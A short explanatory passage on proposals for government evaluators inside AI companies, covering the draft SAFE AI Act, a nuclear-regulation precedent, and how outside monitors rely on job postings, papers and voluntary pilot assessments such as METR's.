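Some US lawmakers want access that doesn't depend on a company's voluntary cooperation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where, according to Scher, the US regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

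An evaluator inside a company could ask which models staff are using, read test results and interview the people who ran the tests. Job postings would still help the evaluator prepare questions. For example, Anthropic's chip-related job postings mentioned plans for simulations in which Claude could learn to check chip designs, so an evaluator could ask whether the team had built them and how well Claude performed.

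Only some developers currently give this kind of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI and DeepSeek didn't. A US law couldn't put inspectors inside DeepSeek's offices in China. For companies like these, outside monitors will have to keep relying on published models and papers, and use job postings and patents to fill in some of the gaps.
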